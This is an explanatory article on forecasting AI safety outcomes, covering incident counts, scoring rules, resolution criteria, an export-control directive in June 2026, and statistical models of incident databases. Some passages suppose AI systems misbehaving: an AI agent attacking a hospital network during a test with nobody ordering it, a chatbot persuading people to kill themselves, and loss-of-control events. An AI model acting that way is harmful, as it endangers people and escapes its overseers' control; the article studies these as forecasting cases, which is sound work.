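# Forecasting AI safety outcomes: incident rates, misuse and evaluation results

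## What is forecast and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting AI safety outcomes means assigning numbers, usually probabilities, to future events related to the harm AI systems do, such as an accident, a fraud that uses a cloned voice, or a test showing that a new model can break into computers. Once the date in the forecast has passed, forecasters check the numbers against what happened. Many of the methods for doing this come from meteorology, where statisticians first devised ways to grade probability forecasts (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

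### Six kinds of outcome

The simplest thing to forecast is a count. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm, and several public databases collect reports of incidents. In Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), the drug company Roche asked forecasters how many healthcare and biotechnology cases the OECD would report for February to May 2026. Forecasters divided their probability among five ranges, from fewer than 75 to 165 or more, and the OECD's own chart determines which range is correct. Yearly totals can be forecast the same way, but Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts the AI Incident Database, includes a warning that the figures for past years keep changing.

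A second kind of outcome is a severe event by a fixed date. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In January 2025, the 135 people who had answered it gave a median probability of 75% and a mean of 64%, so a fair number of them must have given probabilities far below the median.

The scale of misuse is often measured in money. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how much Americans would report losing to cybercrime. The FBI had recorded nearly $21 billion for 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. That total includes a lot of crime in which AI may have played no part. For complaints that mention AI, the FBI counted 22,364 in 2025, with losses of $893 million, a figure that SecureWorld's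 *FBI* (2026) describes as a floor. A forecaster of AI misuse therefore has to choose between a total that is too broad and a count that relies on victims to recognize AI's involvement, which they often can't do.

Evaluation scores are easier to define precisely. Cybench is a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. When the best AI system solved 35% of them, the organisation AI Digest asked survey participants to predict the best score at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 62%, and the actual score was 82%, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the survey.

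A declared risk level is a category that a developer assigns to its own model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High capability for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capability for models that could open unprecedented new ones. In *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would have reported a system rated High or above, before safeguards, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks by the end of 2025. Forecasters on such a question are predicting a company's statement about a model rather than the model's ability.

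The last kind is an internal result that may never become public. Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* covers systems from any developer, including systems that nobody outside the company has used. The question's creator will choose the winning answer once they are 90% confident that a system has met one of the thresholds. If no case is known by 1 January 2030, the question resolves to "none known", even if a laboratory had one.

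### Who makes the forecasts

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are question platforms, where anyone can sign up, state a probability and revise it, and the site publishes a summary of the crowd's forecasts. Manifold is a prediction market, where people use play money to trade shares in an answer and the share price serves as the probability. These probabilities can come from very few people. The 27% that Metaculus showed in January 2025 for OpenAI's CBRN rating came from six forecasters. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025) had one forecaster, so the community forecast was that person's own.

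The organizers of an expert panel choose its members. The largest panel discussed here is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. In a tournament, participants forecast many events over a set period and a scoring formula determines the winner. The choice of respondents affects the results considerably. In LEAP, the median expert put the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%.

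Panels can also cover many risks at once, with some loss of precision. Experts surveyed for MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes under current trends. In that survey, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, but it could also mean the collapse of privacy or of democratic norms, and there is no agreed measure for deciding whether either has collapsed.

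Analysts also forecast with statistical models, mostly to predict counts. They fit a curve to past reports and extend it, using judgement only to choose the curve and the data. Developers also forecast harm from their own products. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* commits the company to evaluating how likely severe harm is once a model is in use, given its safeguards.

Forecasts can give developers time to prepare safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, listed lead time on safety and security measures as a purpose of forecasting, and under the later framework a model that reaches High capability needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. The Forecasting Research Institute aims to inform policymakers and relies on *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities that assume some other event happens. The median LEAP expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related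 catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid, where a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Readers who disagree about the pace of progress can still use both numbers. Others forecast mainly to test themselves. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that staff had registered their predictions for 2025 in advance and found it useful to compare them with events.

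### Base rates and calibration

A *probability forecast* is a number between 0 and 1 for an event that will either happen or not. For a quantity, such as a count, it is a set of probabilities spread over the possible values.

Most forecasts start from a *base rate*, which is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable cases. Good Judgment Open supplied one with its healthcare question, noting that the OECD had recorded 103 cases in February to May 2025, up from 59 in the same months of 2024. If the 2026 count is similar to 2025's, it will be about 103, in the second-lowest answer range. If it grows by the same proportion again, it will be about 180, in the highest. At one point, the crowd put 72.5% on the range from 105 to 134, between the two, and only 2% on the highest. A base rate depends on which past cases a forecaster treats as comparable, and for a fast-growing technology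 that choice can affect the forecast more than the later arithmetic does.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred separate events and about twenty occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, since an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five.

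Good calibration is also cheaper than it sounds. Someone who answers every question with the base rate will be well calibrated and will never tell a dangerous case from a safe one. Statisticians call that missing ability *discrimination*. Waghmare and Ziegel set out how a forecaster's expected penalty splits into parts:

penalty = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The uncertainty term depends only on the events. It is large when each outcome occurs about half the time and small when one outcome almost always occurs, so a raw score is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how hard the questions were.

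### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters with the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. With p for the stated probability, and an outcome of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

(p − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

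The AI Digest survey's questions on OpenAI's declared risk levels show how this scoring works. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its CBRN level from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did, so the score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. The medians for a rise from low to medium were 60% in cybersecurity and 65% in model autonomy. Both levels rose, so the scores are 0.16 and about 0.12. The average of the three is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% on every question, but three questions about one company are far too few to show that the forecasters were poor. A fourth question, on persuasion, was not scored because OpenAI removed the category from its framework.

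The *logarithmic score* takes the probability p that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened and charges a penalty of

−ln(p)

For the CBRN forecast, the log score is −ln(0.30), or about 1.20. The average across the same three questions is 0.72, against 0.69 for a steady 50%, so the forecasts do worse than a steady 50% on both scores. Metaculus uses this formula without the minus sign, so higher is better.

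Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating their true beliefs. Some plausible alternatives lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which the score is the probability placed on the right answer. A forecaster predicting whether a fair die will land on six believes the chance is about 17%. Stating 17% scores 0.72 on average, but stating 5% scores 0.80, so the forecaster scores higher by exaggerating.

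With the Brier score the exaggeration backfires, and a line of algebra shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster has no control over the second term on the right. The first is smallest, at zero, exactly when p equals q.

The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge for probabilities near 0 and 1. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, they get similar Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, but logarithmic penalties of 4.6 and 6.9. Metaculus cites the logarithmic score's sensitivity at these extremes as a reason for using it, since it wants good forecasts of consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Two proper rules can also rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out.

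Statisticians score forecasts of quantities with the continuous ranked probability score, which treats every possible threshold as a yes-or-no question and adds up the Brier scores. If a forecast is a single value, the score is the distance between that value and the actual result, which was 20 percentage points for the median Cybench forecast.

### Rare events and private answers

Forecasts are scored against known outcomes, and AI safety has few of these for two separate reasons. One is that the worst events are rare. Suppose some kind of disaster has a true chance of 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% every year while a second says 0.1%. In every year without a disaster, the second forecaster gets a slightly better score under either rule. The chance of fifty such years in a row is about 60% (0.99^50), so after fifty yearly questions the worse forecaster will more likely than not be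 ahead. Both will also have Brier scores very close to zero, which look excellent but mostly reflect how rare the event is.

*Forecasters What Do They Know* observes that low-probability events also often lack a good class of past cases to compare them with, which weakens the forecaster's starting estimate. Forecasting tools can add a further limit. Metaculus accepts no probability below 0.1% on a yes-or-no question, so it could not record the median LEAP expert's forecast of 0.08% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 in a world of slow progress.

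The other reason is that whoever knows the answer may have an incentive to withhold it. Developers run many of the decisive tests themselves, and a bad result can delay a product or attract regulators. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the international report it covers found that companies' economic incentives hinder transparency. Forecasting a company's test result therefore partly means forecasting its willingness to publish, which people can overestimate or underestimate. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons for their low Cybench forecasts and found that many expected laboratories to keep quiet about high hacking scores. The laboratories were less reluctant to disclose them than these respondents had assumed.

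Some questions count an event only if it is publicly documented. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control* requires at least $100 million in damage and public documentation by 31 December 2026. If a company hid such an event until after that date, the question would resolve No.

The grid below places the kinds of outcome by how often they occur and by who can see the answer.

| | Answer is public | Answer is private |
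|---|---|---|
| Common | Reported incident counts; published evaluation scores; cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | Misuse that victims never report; routine internal test results |
| Rare | A disaster with 50 or more deaths; a declared rise to High or Critical | An unreleased model that crosses a danger threshold; a loss of control that a company keeps to itself |

Misuse appears in both columns because the FBI can add up only the losses that people notice and report. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* repeats the FBI's caution that its AI figures may be too low. A declared risk level belongs in the public column only from the day the developer announces it. Until then it is an internal result, and outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has found nothing or has not yet announced what it found.

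## Writing questions that can be settled

Forecasters call deciding a question's answer *resolution*, and the written rules for doing so *resolution criteria*. Without these rules, two people can watch the same events and score the same forecast differently. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), a draft question submitted in June 2025, had a ten-year horizon and only a link to a news article as its description. Readers cannot tell from the draft whether a war in which armies used AI to pick targets would count, whether deaths over several years would be added together, or who would count them.

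Carlini (2024) complains in *You should forecast the future of AI* that people with confident opinions about AI tend to state them in ways that nobody can refute. For example, they might claim that AI will be as smart as people with PhDs, but not that it will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley.

### The parts of a question

A question that strangers can settle has seven parts: an event, a causal link to AI, a threshold, a deadline, a source that determines the answer, a fallback source, and a rule for *annulment* (closing the question without an answer).

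The definition of the event should cover undramatic cases too. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* concerns deaths from "agentic" AI, but its author left the list of deaths and the counting method for later. A commenter asked whether a hundred deaths from medical AI errors over months or years would be enough, or whether an AI had to do something like blow up an office building.

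Question writers have the most trouble specifying the causal link to AI. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) required only that the attack use large language models (LLMs) "in some important way". The forecast stood at 0.4% when Metaculus resolved the question No, so the phrase probably didn't affect the result, but a borderline attack would have forced someone to decide what "important" means. Other question writers use a "but for" test. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of questions on two forecasting platforms, one Metaculus question counts only events that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement. This test is stricter, but the resolver has to judge what would have happened without the AI.

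A causal clause can also be too narrow. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* counts only AI actions that the operators could not reasonably have predicted, and it excludes cases where operators knew the risk and ignored it. Developers now publish long accounts of their models' known risks, so a disaster could fail the test because the developer had accurately warned of it.

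A threshold needs a unit and a rule for what counts toward the total. A commenter on *Probability of AI-caused disaster* estimated a $1 trillion effect, approximately, on technology shares when the Chinese company DeepSeek's model became popular, and asked whether that counts as damage. The criteria of two questions in the comparison do not explicitly rule it out.

A deadline can apply to the event or to reports of it. Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* requires an official report or a credible article from a major news organisation by 31 December 2035. If a disaster happened in November 2035 and nobody established AI's part in it until the following spring, the question would resolve No.

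A question may also be impossible to settle because its source lacks the data. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert check 100 questions, and three had to be annulled because data was missing. In one case a US government shutdown had halted data collection, and in the other two the permitted sources did not publish the required figure. Naming a fallback source might have saved some of them. For a yearly incident count, the criteria should also set the date for reading the figure, since databases keep revising their counts for past years.

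The annulment rule sets out when missing information should void the question and when it should count as No. It also covers cases where the thing being forecast disappears, as when OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%.

A usable version of the RAND draft might therefore read as follows. Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036 (UTC), will a single event kill at least one million people, with a government inquiry naming an AI system's actions as a necessary cause? The death toll is the World Health Organization's latest estimate as of 31 December 2038 or, if it has published none, the median of peer-reviewed estimates. If an event of that size has occurred but no inquiry has reported by then, the question is void. This version is narrower than the original, and it can't be settled if nobody investigates the disaster.

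### Four wordings for an AI disaster

Forecasters have answered several questions about AI disasters that look interchangeable. The first two are the Metaculus question on AI malfunction and Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. A user copied the third from Carlini's list as Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*. The Forecasting Research Institute put the fourth to its panel.

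| Question | Size | Role of AI | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion in 2021 dollars | A malfunction precipitates the event | Before 2032 |
| Manifold | $1 billion, with each death counted as $10 million | The event follows directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output | A single event; a separate answer for each year-end from 2025 to 2030 |
| Carlini | Forecasters estimate the number of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars | AI is the primary cause | Within three days, by 2027 |
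| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or $100 billion | The event is "AI-driven" | Before the end of 2050 |

Each wording puts a dollar value on a death. Manifold's is explicitly $10 million, and the ratio of the two Metaculus thresholds gives the same figure. Carlini's thresholds of a thousand deaths and a billion dollars imply $1 million a death, and the panel's imply $2 billion. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would pass the size test on Metaculus and Manifold but fall far short of the panel's. A crash that killed 60 people and did little other damage would pass only the panel's. The Manifold question also combines the two kinds of harm, so 60 deaths and $500 million in damage count as $1.1 billion, while the same event meets neither Metaculus threshold.

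The questions differ more in their rules about causation than in the size of disaster they require. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the Metaculus fine print requires an AI system to behave unexpectedly, and it excludes disasters that a human ordered or that human negligence caused, such as a failure to monitor the AI. Carlini asks who is legally or morally at fault. If an engineer reviews and signs off a bridge that an AI designed, a collapse is the engineer's fault and does not count. Manifold's author counts the collapse of a building designed by AI and makes no exception for designs that a human signed off.

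The Manifold market also gives the example of a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves. Those deaths would probably occur over months, outside Carlini's three-day window. Counting them together also seems to conflict with the market's rule against adding up separate incidents.

### One cyberattack under all four

Suppose criminals attack a hospital network. They choose the target and plan the operation, while an AI system finds a vulnerability and writes some of the code. Within two days, 120 patients die and losses reach $3 billion. The harm is large enough to meet every question's threshold, so how each question resolves depends only on its rule about what role AI must have played in causing the harm.

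The Metaculus question resolves No, because the AI did what its users wanted. The Manifold question probably resolves No as well, because its author excludes AI that people use merely as a tool and says that a cyberattack should count only if it would have been impossible without AI. Under Carlini's wording, the fault lies with the criminals. The Forecasting Research Institute's question probably resolves Yes if "AI-driven" covers deliberate use by people. Panel members seem to have read it that way, since they listed human weaponization of AI among the likely routes.

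The answers change if the AI does more of the work.

| Who did what | Metaculus | Manifold | Carlini | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People planned the attack and AI helped | No | Probably No | No | Probably Yes |
| People ordered the attack, and AI planned it and carried it out | No | Yes, if impossible without AI | Probably No | Yes |
| An AI agent attacked during a test, and nobody had ordered it to | Yes, unless poor monitoring was to blame | Yes | Yes, unless the fault lies with its developer | Yes |

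Manifold's entry in the second row depends on a clarification from February 2025, which counts an event if a person tells an AI to cause a disaster but does not supply detailed planning or control. The question's author had earlier promised to annul the question if the AI's role fell between tool and leader, but only in a passage about deepfakes and libel. Forecasters who agree about what is likely to happen can therefore publish very different probabilities solely because their questions are worded differently.

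### The June 2026 directive

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. When the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the median forecast was a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. Two days later, the US government acted against two models that the AI company Anthropic had already released.

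According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, and said the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

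The government backed down in stages, first letting Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies in late June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the directive did not meet its criterion, because the government had to restrict the system's release and both models had already been released. Many people would still say that a major government had just restricted an AI model, but the ruling is a fair reading of the criterion. It also fits the argument, made by panel members who expected a restriction to come late, that governments usually regulate deployment and use rather than publication before release.

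If the question had been about access instead of release, it could well have resolved Yes because of the directive. The resolver would still have had to distinguish what the government did from what the company did. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general public shutdown, so a question about a government cutting off the public could have resolved No even though every user was locked out.

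OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out on 26 June, is a harder case. This time the restriction applied to the first release, but it is unclear whether the government compelled it. OpenAI announced a limited preview for a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company called the arrangement voluntary, although customers needed government clearance. The request would not meet a criterion that requires a directive, but it may meet one that requires only that the government's action limit the release, because OpenAI complied. The Forecasting Research Institute said that it would monitor the case.

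Roytburg and Nolan also quote Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who describes the US approach as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Such a regime may leave no written order for a resolver to cite. A question writer who cares about government control rather than legal form would need to state whether a request counts and what evidence would show that the company felt bound by it.

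### Who decides unclear cases

On Manifold, a question's author often decides how it resolves, so traders have to forecast the author's judgment as well as the event. A trader on Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident* wrote that they would gladly bet the price down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and the answer did not depend on the author's assessment.

The way a question's author handles ambiguous cases can change the market price even when traders' beliefs about AI stay the same. Suppose traders see a 10% chance of a clear incident and a further 20% chance of an ambiguous one. If they expect the author to call half of the ambiguous cases Yes, the fair price is 20%. If the author will annul those cases and return everyone's stake, only the other 80% of outcomes affect profits, so the fair price is 10/80, or 12.5%.

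Question writers can reduce the problem. The person who wrote the $1 billion question promised not to bet on it and answered queries about human involvement. Such answers help people who arrive later but can also change the bet for those who have already traded.

When no official source exists, a committee can settle a question instead. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" that would do this by its own judgement. *Long list of AI questions* words many of its questions to be settled this way, and says that the line between a question fit for a tournament and one that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort is fairly arbitrary. It describes Metaculus as seeking rigorous questions and Manifold as having more of an "anything goes" attitude. A council lets people ask about important things that are hard to define, but its members must be paid to investigate,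 and forecasters have to trust them.

Several judges can also work separately and vote. If each errs on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be wrong on 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Voting helps much less when judges make the same mistake because they read the same misleading article.

### Questions that language models write and settle

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch tested this kind of voting with language models, and also used language models to write the questions. Their system began with 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Agents that could search the web turned these into 14,073 draft questions and added resolution criteria. Other agents then rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it, and the system kept only those with the top rating on all three. After removing duplicates,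 it had 1,499 questions, with answers due between October and December 2025.

Three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro then resolved the questions. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 made the final decision on those. Two of the copies had identical instructions. They disagreed with each other 70 times, and each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, about 100 times, so some of the agreement between the two came from their shared instructions.

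The expert checked 100 questions and found four errors in the automated answers. Two were mistakes, one a wrong "yes" and the other a wrong "no". In the other two cases, the system should have annulled the question. After adjusting for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound and about 95% of the resolutions were correct.

The evidence is weak for their conclusion that their questions are sounder than those on Metaculus. They estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus' 8%. Outside experts who rated 149 of the questions rejected 12 as ambiguous or flawed, which is also about 8%. Saving time is a stronger argument for automation, since resolving a question by hand took an average of 13 minutes even with AI help.

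The system was weakest at recognizing that a question had no valid answer. It caught one of the three questions that should have been annulled, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. The agents also struggled to establish that something had not happened. They got a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list wrong because a web search turned up no report of it. A lack of public reports is equally poor evidence about a company's unpublished test results.

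None of the twelve topics in the question set was AI incidents, and an error rate that is tolerable for ordinary news could ruin a set of questions about rare disasters. About 29% of the 1,499 questions resolved Yes. In a set of 1,000 questions where only 10 should resolve Yes, a resolver that wrongly turned 1% of the others into Yes would add about 10 false disasters to the 10 real ones. A person would need to check every Yes, which takes little work when there are twenty of them, but this would not catch disasters wrongly resolved as No.

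### Precise proxies and vaguer concerns

Precise criteria can also settle a different question from the one people care about. One of the detailed numerical tests in Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* requires AI systems to be responsible for legally restricting access to certain housing or employment for more than 5% of a country's citizens for at least a year. A commenter objected that most people would take the phrase to mean something closer to AI taking over a national government. The measurable version is a *proxy*, something observable that stands in for what people care about.

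One test of a proxy question is how much its answer would change a forecaster's estimate for the larger question. Suppose a forecaster gives a distant catastrophe a 5% chance and a proxy event a 20% chance. The forecaster would raise the 5% to 9% if the proxy event happens and lower it to 4% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the average change is 1.6 percentage points. If the forecaster would stay at 5% either way, the proxy is useless for forecasting the catastrophe, even if it resolves cleanly.

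In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used this idea to choose questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' views on AI risk. They then estimated how much information each question would provide about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

Even well-chosen proxy questions may settle little. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, split into two camps over how much danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. The participants expected one of the best near-term questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the camps, because they disagreed mostly about things that no near-term question could settle.

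Question writers can cover more of a broad concern by asking several narrow questions, but each added question raises the chance that at least one will have to be annulled. If ten questions each have an independent 4% chance of annulment, the chance of losing at least one is about a third (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). The questions closest to the real concern are probably the most likely to be annulled, because their terms are the hardest to define.

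## Projecting incident counts and estimating the underlying rate

The incident count a forecaster has to predict depends heavily on which organisation compiles it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025 from the AI Incident Database, up from 233 for 2024. It also cites the OECD's monitor, which recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone and had a six-month average of 326 a month. At that average, the OECD would record about 3,900 incidents in a year, roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's count for 2025.

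### What each database counts

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Its editors review submissions and also search for cases themselves. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) requires only that someone allege a particular harm or near harm for a case to count as an incident. It excludes a news story about altered street signs that fool image-recognition software, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. It also excludes a warning about deepfakes in online relationships, because the warning had no specific example.

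An entry in the AI Incident Database can cover one victim or thousands. A Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people is one incident. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists a scam that used a fake picture of a missing puppy to get money from a Florida couple, and lists a similar scam against another Florida family as a separate incident. These two scams therefore add twice as much to the count as the Taiwanese one. McGregor and colleagues also proposed a category of *variants*, for events in which the same system causes a similar harm for the same reasons as in a known incident. If editors applied that rule strictly, the count would be closer to the number of kinds of failure than to the number of individual failures.

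The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to collect news in many languages and classify each event. It labels Qantas' plan to cut 850 jobs through outsourcing and AI as an incident, on the grounds that the job losses harm workers. It also lists *hazards*, events that could plausibly lead to harm, such as the spread of data centres in Norway, which the government restricted over fears of power shortages. The figure of 435 for January 2026 excludes hazards, while the running total on the monitor's page includes them.

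According to MIT, its AI Incident Tracker, a third record, uses a language model to classify every case in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity of harm, but adds no new incidents. Classifying severity is hard even for people. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Our World in Data also notes that discussions in 2024 about how to define "serious" incidents produced no agreed standard. A forecast of severe incidents alone would therefore depend a lot on who rates them.

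| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where cases come from | Submissions and editors' searches | Automated collection of news | The AI Incident Database |
| Who or what classifies them | Human editors | Software | A language model |
| What it lists | Incidents | Incidents and hazards | The same incidents, with more labels |
| Latest figure | Incident numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | About 19,011 incidents and hazards on 12 November 2026 | No count of its own |

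The two counts therefore differ partly in how they define an incident and partly in the effort put into collecting incidents. Stanford HAI considers the human-edited records better but says the manual process slows additions and biases coverage toward English-language media and prominent cases.

### The figures for 2026

The AI Incident Database numbers incidents in the order editors add them, so its growth is easy to follow. Editors added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), 108 in the following three months, 109 from February to April 2026, and 148 from May to July. By mid-November, about three and a half months later, the incident numbers had risen by another 210.

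Many of these incidents are old. Of the 148 added from May to July 2026, 144 have a date, and only 56 of those happened during those three months. Another 35 date from earlier in 2026, 41 from 2025, and 12 from 2020 to 2024. Some old cases were found by searching past coverage. Atherton, who compiles the roundups, says that reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election prompted a closer look at the local press, then a search through earlier years. This produced a cluster of 15 incidents, and Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

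Late additions also raise the count for 2025. If the AI Index took its figure of 362 before editors added those 41 incidents, and they have removed nothing since, the total for 2025 is at least 403.

The OECD's running total is less steady. It was about 17,629 when the newest item was from 14 September 2026, 17,048 when the newest was from 16 September, and 19,011 on 12 November. The drop in September could come from merged duplicates or different search settings. The estimated growth rate therefore depends on the starting figure: about 700 items a month from the first September count, or more than 1,000 from the second.

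### The Poisson and negative binomial models

Statisticians usually start with the *Poisson distribution*, which describes how many events happen in a fixed period if they occur independently at a steady average rate. If the expected count is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. If a forecaster expects 215 incidents in a year, the standard deviation is about 15, and the total should fall between about 186 and 244 in 95% of such years.

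Incident counts vary more than a steady Poisson rate would produce, which statisticians call *over-dispersion*. The four quarterly batches from August 2025 to July 2026 have a mean of 116.5 and a variance of about 454, nearly four times the Poisson value. Some of the excess comes from the rising trend, and some from clusters of related incidents. For example, one decision to search Kosovo's press added 15 incidents that were not independent of one another. Clusters can also start outside the database, such as when a new image generator leads to similar scandals at several schools.

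The *negative binomial distribution* allows for this extra variation. It treats the rate itself as uncertain, as if each year had its own randomly drawn rate. With an expected count μ and a dispersion parameter α,

variance = μ + αμ²

When α is zero, the variance equals the Poisson variance. With 215 expected incidents and an α of 0.04, the variance is about 2,064 and the 95% range is roughly 135 to 310, three times as wide as the Poisson range. Both models give the same expected count, so a forecaster who wrongly chooses the Poisson will mainly be overconfident.

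To forecast a trend, analysts let the expected count change from year to year. *Poisson regression* does this by fitting a line to its logarithm:

ln λ(t) = a + bt

The expected count grows by a factor of e^b each year, so if b is 0.37, it grows by about 45% a year. Assuming that this percentage stays constant has little effect on a forecast for next year but a very large effect on a forecast for five years ahead.

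### How the November 2025 model works

In November 2025, a team at an AI forecasting hackathon trained a model of this kind on the AI Incident Database. They used MIT's labels to sort incidents into seven types of risk, such as misinformation and misuse by malicious actors.

The team began with yearly totals. Growth was much faster after about 2021 than before, so one growth rate would have fitted both periods badly. They added a *hinge*, a term that allows the slope to change at a chosen date. In simplified form,

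ln λ(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − 2021)

The growth parameter is b before 2021 and b + c afterwards. The team also let the curve bend slightly, but penalized large coefficients to keep it from following short-term fluctuations. They gave recent years more weight in the fit. A further step smoothed out dips, so the model could hardly have forecast a fall in incidents.

Since 2025 wasn't over, the team estimated the full-year total by dividing the count so far by the share of a year's incidents recorded by the same month in past data. If that share were 70%, for example, 210 incidents so far would give an estimate of 300 for the year.

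They then divided the totals among the seven types of risk. They used a second regression to estimate each type's share from past years, with extra weight on types whose share had recently surged. They blended these estimates with the types' historical shares and with equal shares of one-seventh, and relied more on this blend for distant years. This prevents a recent surge in one type from dominating the forecast.

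Finally, they simulated many futures. Each simulation varied the fitted curve in line with the model's past errors, drew yearly growth from an over-dispersed process based on the negative binomial, and drew a random set of shares near the predicted ones. It then assigned incidents to types so that the counts for each type added up to the total and none declined. The median is the middle simulated result, and the 90% interval contains the central 90% of results.

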